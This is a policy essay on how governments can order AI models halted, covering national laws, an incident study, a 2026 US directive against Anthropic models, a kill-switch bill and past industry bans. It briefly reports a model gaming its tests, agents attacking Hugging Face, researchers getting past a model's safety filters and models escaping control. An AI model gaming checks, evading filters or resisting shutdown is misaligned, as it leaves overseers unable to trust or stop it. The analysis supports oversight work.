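To stop a dangerous AI model, a government needs officials with the authority to order a shutdown and engineers who can carry it out. In June 2026 the American government forced two of the world's most capable models offline within hours, though no AI law gave it that power. Chinese regulators can suspend an AI service under written rules, but those rules deal mainly with forbidden content.

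### What an order can stop

A government might want to halt a model's training, its release, a public service that uses it, or a system already running. Halting training can prevent a dangerous ability from developing. Halting a release keeps the public from misusing a finished model, though the company's own staff and agents can still use it. Suspending a service cuts off its users but leaves the model on the company's servers.

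A running system is the hardest to stop, because an AI agent may have work in progress on many computers. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control them. If the developer stops the model from answering, other systems may still carry out instructions it has already sent. If the company using the agent shuts down its own server, someone can restart the program elsewhere. Cutting the power may destroy logs that investigators need, and doesn't reverse payments the agent has already made.

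### Who may order a halt

Perez also surveyed 40 AI laws, executive orders, standards, international principles and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, which could be a public power to order a halt, a company duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the ability to stop. The seven are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The table shows the main powers they give to public authorities.

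| Place | Who may order a halt | When | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Internet regulator and other agencies | A company refuses to correct a breach, or the case is serious | A public service |
| EU | European Commission | It considers this necessary | The supply of a general-purpose model |
| EU | National market authorities | A system presents a risk | The supply of the system, and sometimes its use |
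| South Korea | Head of any central agency | People's lives or bodies are in imminent danger | A running system |
| South Korea | Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation finds a breach of safety duties | The breach, which may mean the service |
| Vietnam | State agencies | A serious incident has occurred | A running system and its supply |
| United States | Nobody, under federal AI law | | |

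None of the seven gives a government power over training. So far, companies have decided when to interrupt it. Perez reports that Anthropic reversed part of a model's training in February 2026 after finding that the model was gaming its tests, and froze some training environments in April. Anthropic disclosed neither step until August. That month, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's highest danger level for hacking. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, but development continued.

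The EU requires a company that supplies a high-risk AI system to build in a stop button or something similar. A business that uses the system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. The EU has postponed these duties, among others, until at least December 2027. Public authorities may not press the stop button themselves, but national authorities can order a company to recall a risky system, which can include disabling it. The company may have up to 15 working days to comply. For general-purpose models, which include the frontier models, the European Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

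South Korea can act faster on paper. Any agency head can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown, and the recipient must comply unless it has a good reason not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function, so a company may be unable to carry out the request. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because every agency holds it and no institution exists to prepare for using it.

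Vietnam, a one-party state, assigns responsibility more completely than any other country in the survey. Under its law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. Businesses and people using the system must record the incident and help. State agencies can also order a suspension or recall. The main weakness is that all these duties begin only after an incident. For older systems, which have 12 to 18 months to comply with the law, officials can also order a halt if they determine the system might cause serious harm. But Vietnam has no frontier developer, so at most it could stop people in Vietnam from using a foreign model.

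China's rules serve to control information. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct the problem. Newer rules, in force since July 2026, cover services that imitate human conversation and personality. A provider that discovers a "major security threat" must limit or stop the service and keep the records. This requirement could cover some real dangers, but only in this type of product, so it would not apply to a coding agent that had copied itself to another company's server.

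The only binding American rule in the survey is a California law on labeling. It requires a company that licenses out its AI to revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that a customer has removed the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. The system keeps running everywhere else. Another California law, SB 53, requires developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services if a model deceives them in order to escape their control and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The law doesn't give the office the power to stop the model.

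### Comparing the seven by regime type

Four of the seven documents with a binding stop requirement come from democracies or, in the EU's case, a union made up almost entirely of them. The other three come from China and Vietnam. But the survey covers many more documents from democracies. Among its national and regional laws and policies, three of the four from autocracies contain a binding stop requirement, compared with four of the 24 from the EU, the United States and South Korea.

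Autocracies' apparently large advantage shrinks if similar laws are counted together. Thirteen of the 24 are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all address the same problem. If they count as one, the democratic figure becomes four of 12. If we compare governments instead of counting laws, the EU, South Korea and Vietnam have laws that provide for stopping a system in operation, while China and the United States don't.

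These counts are weak evidence about regime type. The comparison includes only two autocracies, and Perez did not set out to sample countries evenly. The counts also give California's labeling rule the same weight as South Korea's emergency shutdown. Most importantly, they leave out general powers that a government could use on AI, such as export controls and emergency law. China has had a national emergency system since the early 2000s, and Zhang and colleagues say it assigns responsibilities clearly and mobilizes resources quickly. In an AI disaster, officials would probably use that system before the chatbot rules.

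### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Laws show what officials may do, but not whether anyone acts in time. To check this, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses. He had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents under rules he had fixed in advance. Where they disagreed, he decided some cases himself and applied set rules to the rest. He removed 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part. He did not count a company as having stopped a harm if it withdrew its product after the harm was complete.

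| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The system was stopped | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal authority | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 |
| Total | 1,213 |

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, companies made 76 by withdrawing or suspending a system, government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, platforms or cloud providers made 34, and automatic cutoffs accounted for only 32.

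In 632 incidents a stop was possible but absent, and in 506 of those legal authority was missing. That suggests governments could achieve a lot just by giving someone the power to act. However, the figure depends heavily on one of Perez's rules, which treats harm from deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a legal problem. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Someone who thinks the real obstacle is detecting such content would classify many of those cases as technical.

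The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed only 60 percent of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, most chosen because they were difficult, and changed the classification in five. The database probably makes stopping look rarer than it is, since a stop that quietly prevents harm is unlikely to be reported.

The result is different for agentic systems, which act over several steps with little supervision. In 35 incidents involving them, a stop was possible but absent, and in 30 of those the technology for it was missing. One was a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white truck that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky. Nobody could have prevented that crash by ordering the car to stop. A democratic or autocratic government can require companies to work on better controls,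 but it cannot create those controls by decree.

Even these 30 cases are only a rough guide to frontier AI. Fifteen involved vehicles, eight robots, and only six software agents. The database snapshot is from May 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Only two of its incidents involved a system resisting a stop. In one, a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over.

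An autocracy may have an advantage when a government lacks only the legal authority to halt a model, because its officials can often act without that authority. But most incidents of that kind involved false information, unfair treatment or financial loss. For the autonomous systems most relevant to loss of control, the usual obstacle was one that all governments face.

### The June 2026 directive

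On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had filters that diverted risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations working on cyber defense. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then got past Fable's filters and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

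The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The department ordered the company to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Anthropic obeyed and objected publicly on the same day. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger, and the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the filters. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities and applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set by statute that was "transparent,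 fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

The government has never published the directive or its legal basis. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks it probably relied on export control regulations. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that these rules cover information as well as goods, and treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The Commerce Department can immediately impose a license requirement on one company by letter. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

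Rozenshtein finds this basis plausible but is unsure how much it covers. A model's weights are technology that a company could export, but Fable's users never received them. They sent questions to Anthropic's servers and got answers back. Export rules had not traditionally covered that kind of remote use, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would extend the rules to include it.

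The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He also said the technique could help make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including weaker and older ones, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger, but the government did not publish the evidence that might have shown Anthropic was wrong.

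Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. It worked with the government to train a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce."

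### OpenAI's delayed release

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was due for release while Anthropic's models were still offline. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to offer it only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed but said it didn't want this to become the normal way of releasing models. About 20 organizations got access at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

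Government testers examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer their questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light," but a White House official denied it, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official cited a June 2 executive order that set up voluntary testing and ruled out using it to create mandatory licenses.

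OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion, even if the official was right about the law, because it had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market.

### Decisive government or unchecked power?

The June directive is a clear counterexample to the argument that American officials need a new law to stop a company. The government acted three days after the release and the company complied the same evening, which is as fast as anyone could expect of an autocracy.

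The president's administration was able to move quickly because it acted without Congress or the courts. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review. The Transformer commentary *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable" instrument the administration had. The order contained no published test for when the models could return, whereas American aviation regulators specify what an airline must repair before a grounded aircraft can fly again.

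There were also grounds to suspect that a grudge motivated the directive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier that year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that he had been right. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. OpenAI's delay counts somewhat against this suspicion, since it shows that officials were worried about more than one company's model, although OpenAI received only a request, while Anthropic received an order.

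The government's best defense is that even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can justify a short halt, but this depends on how much the halt reduces the danger. If an attacker could get the same help from several other models, withdrawing Fable barely reduced the danger, however severe the attack might have been. The organizations using Mythos to find and repair weaknesses also lost their best tool. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, criticized the order for hurting cyber defenders and angering Europeans.

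On the available evidence, the directive was probably a false alarm, or at least much broader than the problem required. In an open society, there were some ways to correct it. Anthropic could publish and dispute the government's reasoning, reporters could find out about Amazon's role, and the company could have sued. None of this stopped the order from taking effect, and the models returned only when officials were satisfied. In this case, the democratic checks worked mostly through publicity, which helps when the government has stopped too much. They would not have helped if the administration had ignored a real danger, because nobody could have forced it to issue the directive.

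### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

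TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the Secretary could act after a loss-of-control event, or after a model's unintended behavior had caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and records, and the Secretary would have to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so at the maximum rate the smallest of them would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days.

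The House bill would be a great improvement on a secret letter under export law, because everyone would know who could order a halt and when. But its damage thresholds would be met only after people had died or lost a lot of money. The loss-of-control condition could allow earlier action. Rozen (2026) reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that it covers a risky action the developer did not intend. That is broad enough to catch a real escape early, but a hostile administration could also use it against a company over a minor fault.

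It's unclear whether the Secretary could stop a model that was still in testing, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware describes the power as applying to models in use. Perez says the bill does not cover servers, chips or the power supply, and does not specify the order of the steps.

The bill probably wouldn't have authorized the June directive, since Fable had caused no deaths and had done what its user asked. A president could therefore still use export controls in a similar case, unless Congress limited them too.

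House Democrats have since chosen Lieu as their caucus chair. In late November he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill had not passed by early December.

### Informal pressure in China

In June 2025 more than 13 million Chinese students took the university entrance exams. News reports said that several of the country's most popular chatbots, including those of Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot, stopped answering questions about photographs during exam hours. A student could otherwise have photographed an exam question and asked for the answer. The chatbots told users that the feature was off to keep the exams fair.

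The companies made no public announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether officials ordered the suspension, asked for it or signalled that they expected it. Competing companies all switched off a popular feature nationwide at the same time, which few governments could achieve without publishing an order.

Written penalties explain little of this obedience. Under the 2026 rules on humanlike AI, the largest fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $28,000, even when a service has harmed people's health or killed them. That is a negligible sum for a large company, which has more to fear from officials' other powers. They decide whether it can register its next model, and they can investigate its managers, withdraw subsidies or tell state-owned companies to stop buying from it. A company that thought a request was unlawful would also have little hope of winning in court, so a phone call from the right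 official can achieve more than a formal suspension order.

For the same reason, the survey of laws probably understates the Chinese government's power to halt a model. The law may require a regulator to warn a company and give it time to correct a breach before suspending its service, but sufficiently alarmed officials could probably get the service taken offline the same day.

The exam suspension was an easy test, though. Everyone knew the dates in advance, the feature was off for only a few hours at a time, and most parents would have approved. Stopping a leading company's best model for months because of a disputed warning would be much harder for officials who want China to catch up with the United States. Informal power also has no set conditions for its use. South Korean law at least specifies when an agency head can act. A Chinese official who receives an alarming test result may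 have no rule requiring him to act, and may prefer to wait until he knows what his superiors want.

American officials also use informal pressure, as they did when OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6, but an American company can do more about it than a Chinese one. OpenAI said publicly that it disliked the arrangement, and if it had refused, officials would have needed a legal basis to go further. Judging by the directive against Anthropic, they might have found one quickly.

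### Why downloadable weights limit any halt

All the halts described so far depended on a company switching something off on its own servers. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the developer's help. If 10,000 people have copies and 99 percent obey an order to delete them, 100 people still have the weights and can make more copies.

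American regulators have already had trouble verifying deletion. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app, to destroy face recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Perez explains that the regulator had to rely on the company's sworn statement of deletion, because outsiders can't easily confirm that no copy remains. A copy may also be hard to recognize if someone has trained it further. Deletion would be harder to verify for a public model than for a single known company like Everalbum, because the people who download it may be anonymous and live anywhere.

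The June directive ran into this limit. In Anthropic's tests, one of the models that reproduced Fable's exploit code was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights. The Commerce Department could cut off access to Fable but could not recall downloaded copies of Kimi. In *The Wrong Lever*, newsletter writer adakonig argues that such orders even push people toward open models, because the orders work only on systems whose operators comply.

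After a model is published, governments can still tell the websites that distribute models to remove it, though none of the laws in Perez's survey is addressed to those sites. They can also order cloud companies to stop running it. The largest models need expensive chips, so such orders would leave most people unable to use them, at least until smaller models caught up. A foreign government or a well-funded criminal group with its own chips could still run them.

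Published weights weaken the Chinese government's ability to halt a model more than the American government's. The Chinese government has great power over its companies, but it can't retrieve weights they have already published. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs private, so if the US government can stop three or four companies, it can stop most access to the most capable models. China's best opportunity to halt a dangerous model comes before its developer publishes the weights, so officials would have to recognize the danger by then.

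## How states have stopped or redirected whole industries

In 2021 the Chinese government shut down most of the world's largest Bitcoin mining industry and a $100 billion tutoring industry, each within a few months. Few democratic governments could have done that so quickly. But both industries partly came back, and democracies have sometimes halted dangerous activities about as fast.

### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

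Among the industries China has banned, Bitcoin mining is the closest parallel to AI, because it also needs large buildings full of computers and a lot of electricity. Miners run specialized computers that compete to solve puzzles, and the winners earn new bitcoins.

In May 2021 a committee of China's cabinet demanded an end to Bitcoin mining, and several provinces responded with their own measures (Baker McKenzie, *China's central bank declares all cryptocurrency transactions illegal*, 2021). Sichuan, whose cheap hydropower had attracted many miners, announced in June that it had found 26 suspected projects and would close any it confirmed were mining (China Daily, *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining*, 2021). Industry analysts estimated that over 70 percent of the country's mining capacity went offline within one week that month (Fortune, 2021).

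A national order followed in September. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reports that the order banned new projects, barred power companies from supplying miners, and made the ban a criterion for judging local governments' energy savings. Existing projects had some time to close, and the order moved control of the crackdown from provinces and cities to the central government, according to CoinDesk (2021).

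The table's earlier figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group that estimates each country's share of the world's Bitcoin mining power from data that groups of miners report. The later figures come from Hashrate Index, published by the mining services company Luxor. Its 2025 figure appears in Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, and its newest appears in Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026). The two series use different methods, which may explain part of the fall between 2022 and 2025.

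| Date | China's share of world mining power | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021, just before the ban | 46% | Cambridge |
| July–August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14% | Hashrate Index |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

The ban doesn't explain the whole fall in China's share of Bitcoin mining from 75 percent. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* points out that the share was already shrinking before the ban. But the ban clearly worked at first. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) notes that global mining power fell by 38 percent in June 2021. That is better evidence than China's reported share of zero, because miners who hid their location and kept mining would still have counted towards the global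 total.

The figure of zero was probably wrong. Miners could hardly have built hidden sites with a fifth of the world's capacity in September alone. In *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance considers it more likely that many had kept mining all summer, routing their connections through foreign servers, and then became less careful. Some used electricity from outside the public grid or spread their machines over many small sites.

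Other miners took their machines abroad. Between April and August 2021, the American share of global Bitcoin mining rose from 16.8 to 35.4 percent and Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 percent. By December, mining worldwide had almost recovered. The Chinese government said it banned mining partly to cut carbon emissions, but research cited by the Cambridge group suggests that the ban made Bitcoin's environmental impact worse.

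### How mining survived the ban

Bitcoin mining is still illegal in China, but it has returned. Channels TV attributes this partly to higher Bitcoin prices and partly to local governments that were short of cash and had built too many data centers. Canaan, a large maker of mining machines, earned 2.8 percent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024. When officials in Xinjiang closed sites in December 2025, about 13 percent of China's capacity went offline, but Philpot concludes that operators mostly moved rather than quit.

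The most revealing case of local protection began before the ban, when the central government was already discouraging crypto mining. Xiao Yi, the Communist Party chief of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, gave mining companies money and electricity from 2017 to 2021. Shen (2023) reports in *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes* that mining used a tenth of the city's power. Xiao presented one company as a model of cloud computing and big data, and told it to "put up a performance" for visiting inspectors. In August 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for abusing his power and taking about $17 million in bribes.

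Higher authorities noticed his scheme partly because of a business dispute. According to The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021), the foreign company that owned the machines sued to get them back, met resistance from the local government and sought help through the German embassy. The case reached China's Supreme Court. Without a foreign customer's complaint, a site with hundreds of thousands of machines might have stayed hidden for longer.

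Lieberthal and Oksenberg's model of fragmented authoritarianism, in which ministries and provinces cannot give one another orders, helps explain how this could happen in a one-party state. A city's energy office takes professional guidance from the energy ministry, but the city government pays its staff and chooses its head. If Beijing bans mining and the city's party chief wants the revenue, the office's head must disobey either the ministry or his boss.

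National leaders can break this resistance with what China scholars call campaign-style enforcement. They name one goal as urgent, judge officials by it, send inspectors and punish a few people as a warning to the rest. This produces quick results, but it pulls staff away from other work, and local officials return to their own priorities once the leaders turn to something else. When Beijing hosted an international summit in November 2014, officials closed factories across the region and took half the city's cars off the road each day. The sky turned blue, but the smog returned soon after the summit ended.

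The mining ban followed a similar course. Late in 2021 the planning ministry told local authorities to find and shut down remaining projects, and state-owned organizations caught mining could face punitive electricity prices, according to Forkast. By 2025 miners with cheap power were operating again, until Xinjiang's officials began a new round of closures. A halt on a dangerous AI model would have to last longer than that, because the model would still be dangerous after enforcement eased.

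### The ban on school tutoring

In July 2021 the Chinese government banned companies from teaching core school subjects for profit. Existing companies had to become nonprofits or stop. The policy mainly concerned children aged 6 to 15, and its stated aims were affordable education, fairer access and a lighter workload, according to *China launches education industry reforms, November 2021* (New Zealand Embassy in Beijing, 2021).

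Over 90 percent of tutoring businesses in China closed after the country's tutoring ban, according to research cited in *LLMersion* (2026). In *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared cities that had many schoolchildren, and so a large tutoring market, with cities that had fewer. They estimate that the ban eliminated more than three million job openings in four months. The government was encouraging arts and sports classes, but these shrank too, partly because the same people often owned both kinds of business.

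After China's crackdown on private tutoring, parents still wanted their children to do well in the same exams. *China's private tutoring firms emerge from the shadows after crackdown* (Hall and Chen, 2024) describes schools that taught behind closed curtains and sold mathematics as "logical thinking." Families who could afford it paid up to 800 yuan (about $110) a class for tutors to come to their homes. Bloomberg's *China's $100 Billion Tutoring Ban Backfires, Spawning Black Market* (2023) reports that many middle-class families ended up with a heavier burden. A study cited in *Priced In or Bet On?* (2026) found that the ban also pushed up property values near good schools. *What happens when you restrict tutoring, but the competition remains?* (Pedro, 2026) summarizes a review of the small body of research so far, which found that the pressure on children had not gone away.

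Observers disagree about whether the government later eased the crackdown. Hall and Chen found signs of a quiet retreat in 2024, including fewer inspections and an 11.4 percent rise in tutoring licenses in six months. An economist at the bank ING told them that China was unlikely to admit the crackdown had been "a little too forceful." Trivium China's *False hope* (2024) rejected this reading, arguing that official support covered only subjects such as art and music, and that illegal tutoring survived because small, scattered tutors are expensive to police.

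Official policy since then supports Trivium's view. China Education Daily reported that the education ministry met in Shandong in October 2026 to make the policy routine and lasting. On December 2, according to Eastmoney, the party and the cabinet again ordered strict control of academic tutoring. Yet the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao had reported in June that tutoring had returned disguised as after-school care.

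The largest companies mostly obeyed and switched to other businesses. Of 15 well-known tutoring companies examined by the business site Huxiu (2026), nine had adapted, three were struggling and three had gone. New Oriental, which moved into adult education, tourism and online shopping, had revenue of $5.7 billion in its latest financial year, up from $4.3 billion before the ban. A handful of frontier AI developers would be more like New Oriental than like a tutor who visits children at home, because officials know who they are and they have other products to sell if they stop making the dangerous one.

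### The wider crackdown on technology companies

Tutoring was one target of a broader campaign. In November 2020, financial regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling more than $34 billion of shares, two days before the sale was due. Its founder, the billionaire Jack Ma, had criticized them in a speech less than two weeks earlier. The following April, the competition regulator fined Alibaba, which Ma had also founded, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). In July, the internet regulator told app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it had listed its shares in New York. In August, the government limited children to three hours of online games a week.

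None of these companies fought back in court. But the crackdown helped erase more than $1 trillion from their market value, and the economy was slowing. In April 2022 the party's leaders promised to support internet companies, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping publicly met Ma and other business leaders. Investors had some power over policy by December 2023. When regulators published draft limits on online game spending that month, share prices plunged, and the draft disappeared from the regulator's website about a month later.

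In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes a cycle in Chinese regulation of technology, in which regulators are lenient for a long time, suddenly become severe, and then relax again. Lower-level officials wait for a signal from the top and then all act at once to show their loyalty. If AI regulation works the same way, the Chinese government would do little about a developer until a top leader became alarmed. It might then stop much more than the dangerous model, and relax again when growth suffered.

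### Scientists who stopped their own research

The best-known halt in a democracy began with a published letter from scientists, not a government order. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumors, into a form that could multiply inside bacteria. Nobody had yet shown that either was dangerous.

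The request had no legal force, but no scientist is known to have ignored it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for experiments judged riskier. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, issued binding rules for its grant holders in June 1976. It began relaxing them within a few years, as experiments suggested the danger was smaller than people had feared.

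Expertise mattered more than state power here. The people who understood the risk could also stop the work, and they were few enough to know one another. They gave up little by waiting. Restraint became harder once biotechnology companies appeared. In 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work.

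Frontier AI also depends on a small number of experts, but its developers are racing each other. Berg's colleagues risked losing a few months and perhaps a prize when they paused their experiments. An AI company that stops alone may lose its customers and investors, as Anthropic implied when it dropped its pledge to pause.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not overcome it. On March 10, 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

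China's aviation regulator grounded its airlines' 96 Boeing 737 MAX planes the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 10, 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it had no basis to do the same, and grounded the planes only on March 13, after new satellite data showed that the flight had followed a similar path to the Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018.

China was right to ground the plane, and it did so two days before the United States and on less evidence. But Australia, Britain and the European Union also grounded it before the United States did, so regime type is a poor explanation for the American delay. The FAA had a conflict of interest that the others lacked, because it had approved the plane and Boeing is a major American exporter. It had also let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification. The Chinese regulator had less to lose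 by grounding an American plane, especially during a trade war and while a Chinese company was developing a competitor, so its response to a fault in a Chinese plane would be a fairer test of Chinese regulation.

The two days in March also mattered less than the four months before them. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the planes might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency had the expertise to see the danger, but it only warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

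Congress later made that analysis public, and a House committee published a long report on the failures of Boeing and the FAA. The FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020, with redesigned software. China approved it in December 2021, but no Chinese airline carried passengers on one until January 2023. By then, relations with Washington may have mattered as much as safety.

For AI, this suggests a foreign regulator may be the quickest to restrict a dangerous model. American officials have more to lose from halting OpenAI than European or Chinese officials do, and the Chinese government would be in the FAA's position if the model came from DeepSeek. But a foreign regulator can block a model only in its own country. Grounding the 737 MAX in China protected Chinese airline passengers, but a national ban would do little against a model that had escaped onto the internet.

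### Germany's nuclear reactors

A democracy can also close a whole industry by order. In 2010 Germany's government extended the lives of all 17 of the country's nuclear reactors. Days after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, it took the seven oldest offline for three months. That summer parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, delayed by the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

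No operator defied the order. Unlike Chinese miners, the operators could not move or hide their plants, but they could sue. A court ruled that the sudden shutdown of one plant had been unlawful because officials had not given its owner a proper hearing, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the wider phase-out.

Public fear drove the decision, as it had driven the American drug law after thalidomide, and an important state election was two weeks away. A serious AI accident abroad might likewise let an elected government quickly adopt measures it had refused for years.

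### How a halt on frontier AI would differ

Frontier AI would be easier to stop than cryptocurrency mining or tutoring in several ways. China had many miners and tutors, but only a few of its companies can train a frontier model. Training one takes thousands of expensive chips running for weeks or months, and a site that large needs a grid connection that the power company knows about. The mining ban took effect fastest where officials could cut off the electricity.

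However, cutting the power is a crude method for AI. A mining site does one thing, but an AI data center may be training a dangerous model for one customer while running hospital software for another. The September 2021 order told officials to distinguish mining from cloud computing, which Xiao's inspectors evidently failed to do. An AI company would not even need to disguise a forbidden training run, since it looks much like a permitted one from outside. Inspectors would need access to the machines' records and the expertise to interpret them.

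Chinese computing power is also spread out. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, Guizhou province has more than fifty data centers, but their combined AI capacity is only about a quarter that of one xAI site in Memphis. Chinese companies also rent computing power in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. If Beijing halted AI training at home, some developers might continue in those countries, as cryptocurrency miners did in Kazakhstan, unless the order also covered their work abroad.

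Partial compliance with a halt would achieve less than it did with mining, but it might still help. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is about 18 percent. If eight obey the halt and two continue, the chance falls to about 4 percent. But if every developer is using a method that reliably produces an uncontrollable model, a single developer that ignores the halt is enough to cause the catastrophe.

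The greatest difference between halting cryptocurrency mining and halting AI is what a government would have to give up. The September 2021 order described mining as contributing little to the economy, whereas AI is a national priority. The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025, which set the 90 percent adoption target for 2030, also set a target of more than 70 percent in six key areas by 2027. A halt on one frontier model would not necessarily prevent China from meeting the 2027 target, because factories and offices can use older models. A long halt on training would be much harder to reconcile with the targets, and officials would have to explain why they had missed them.

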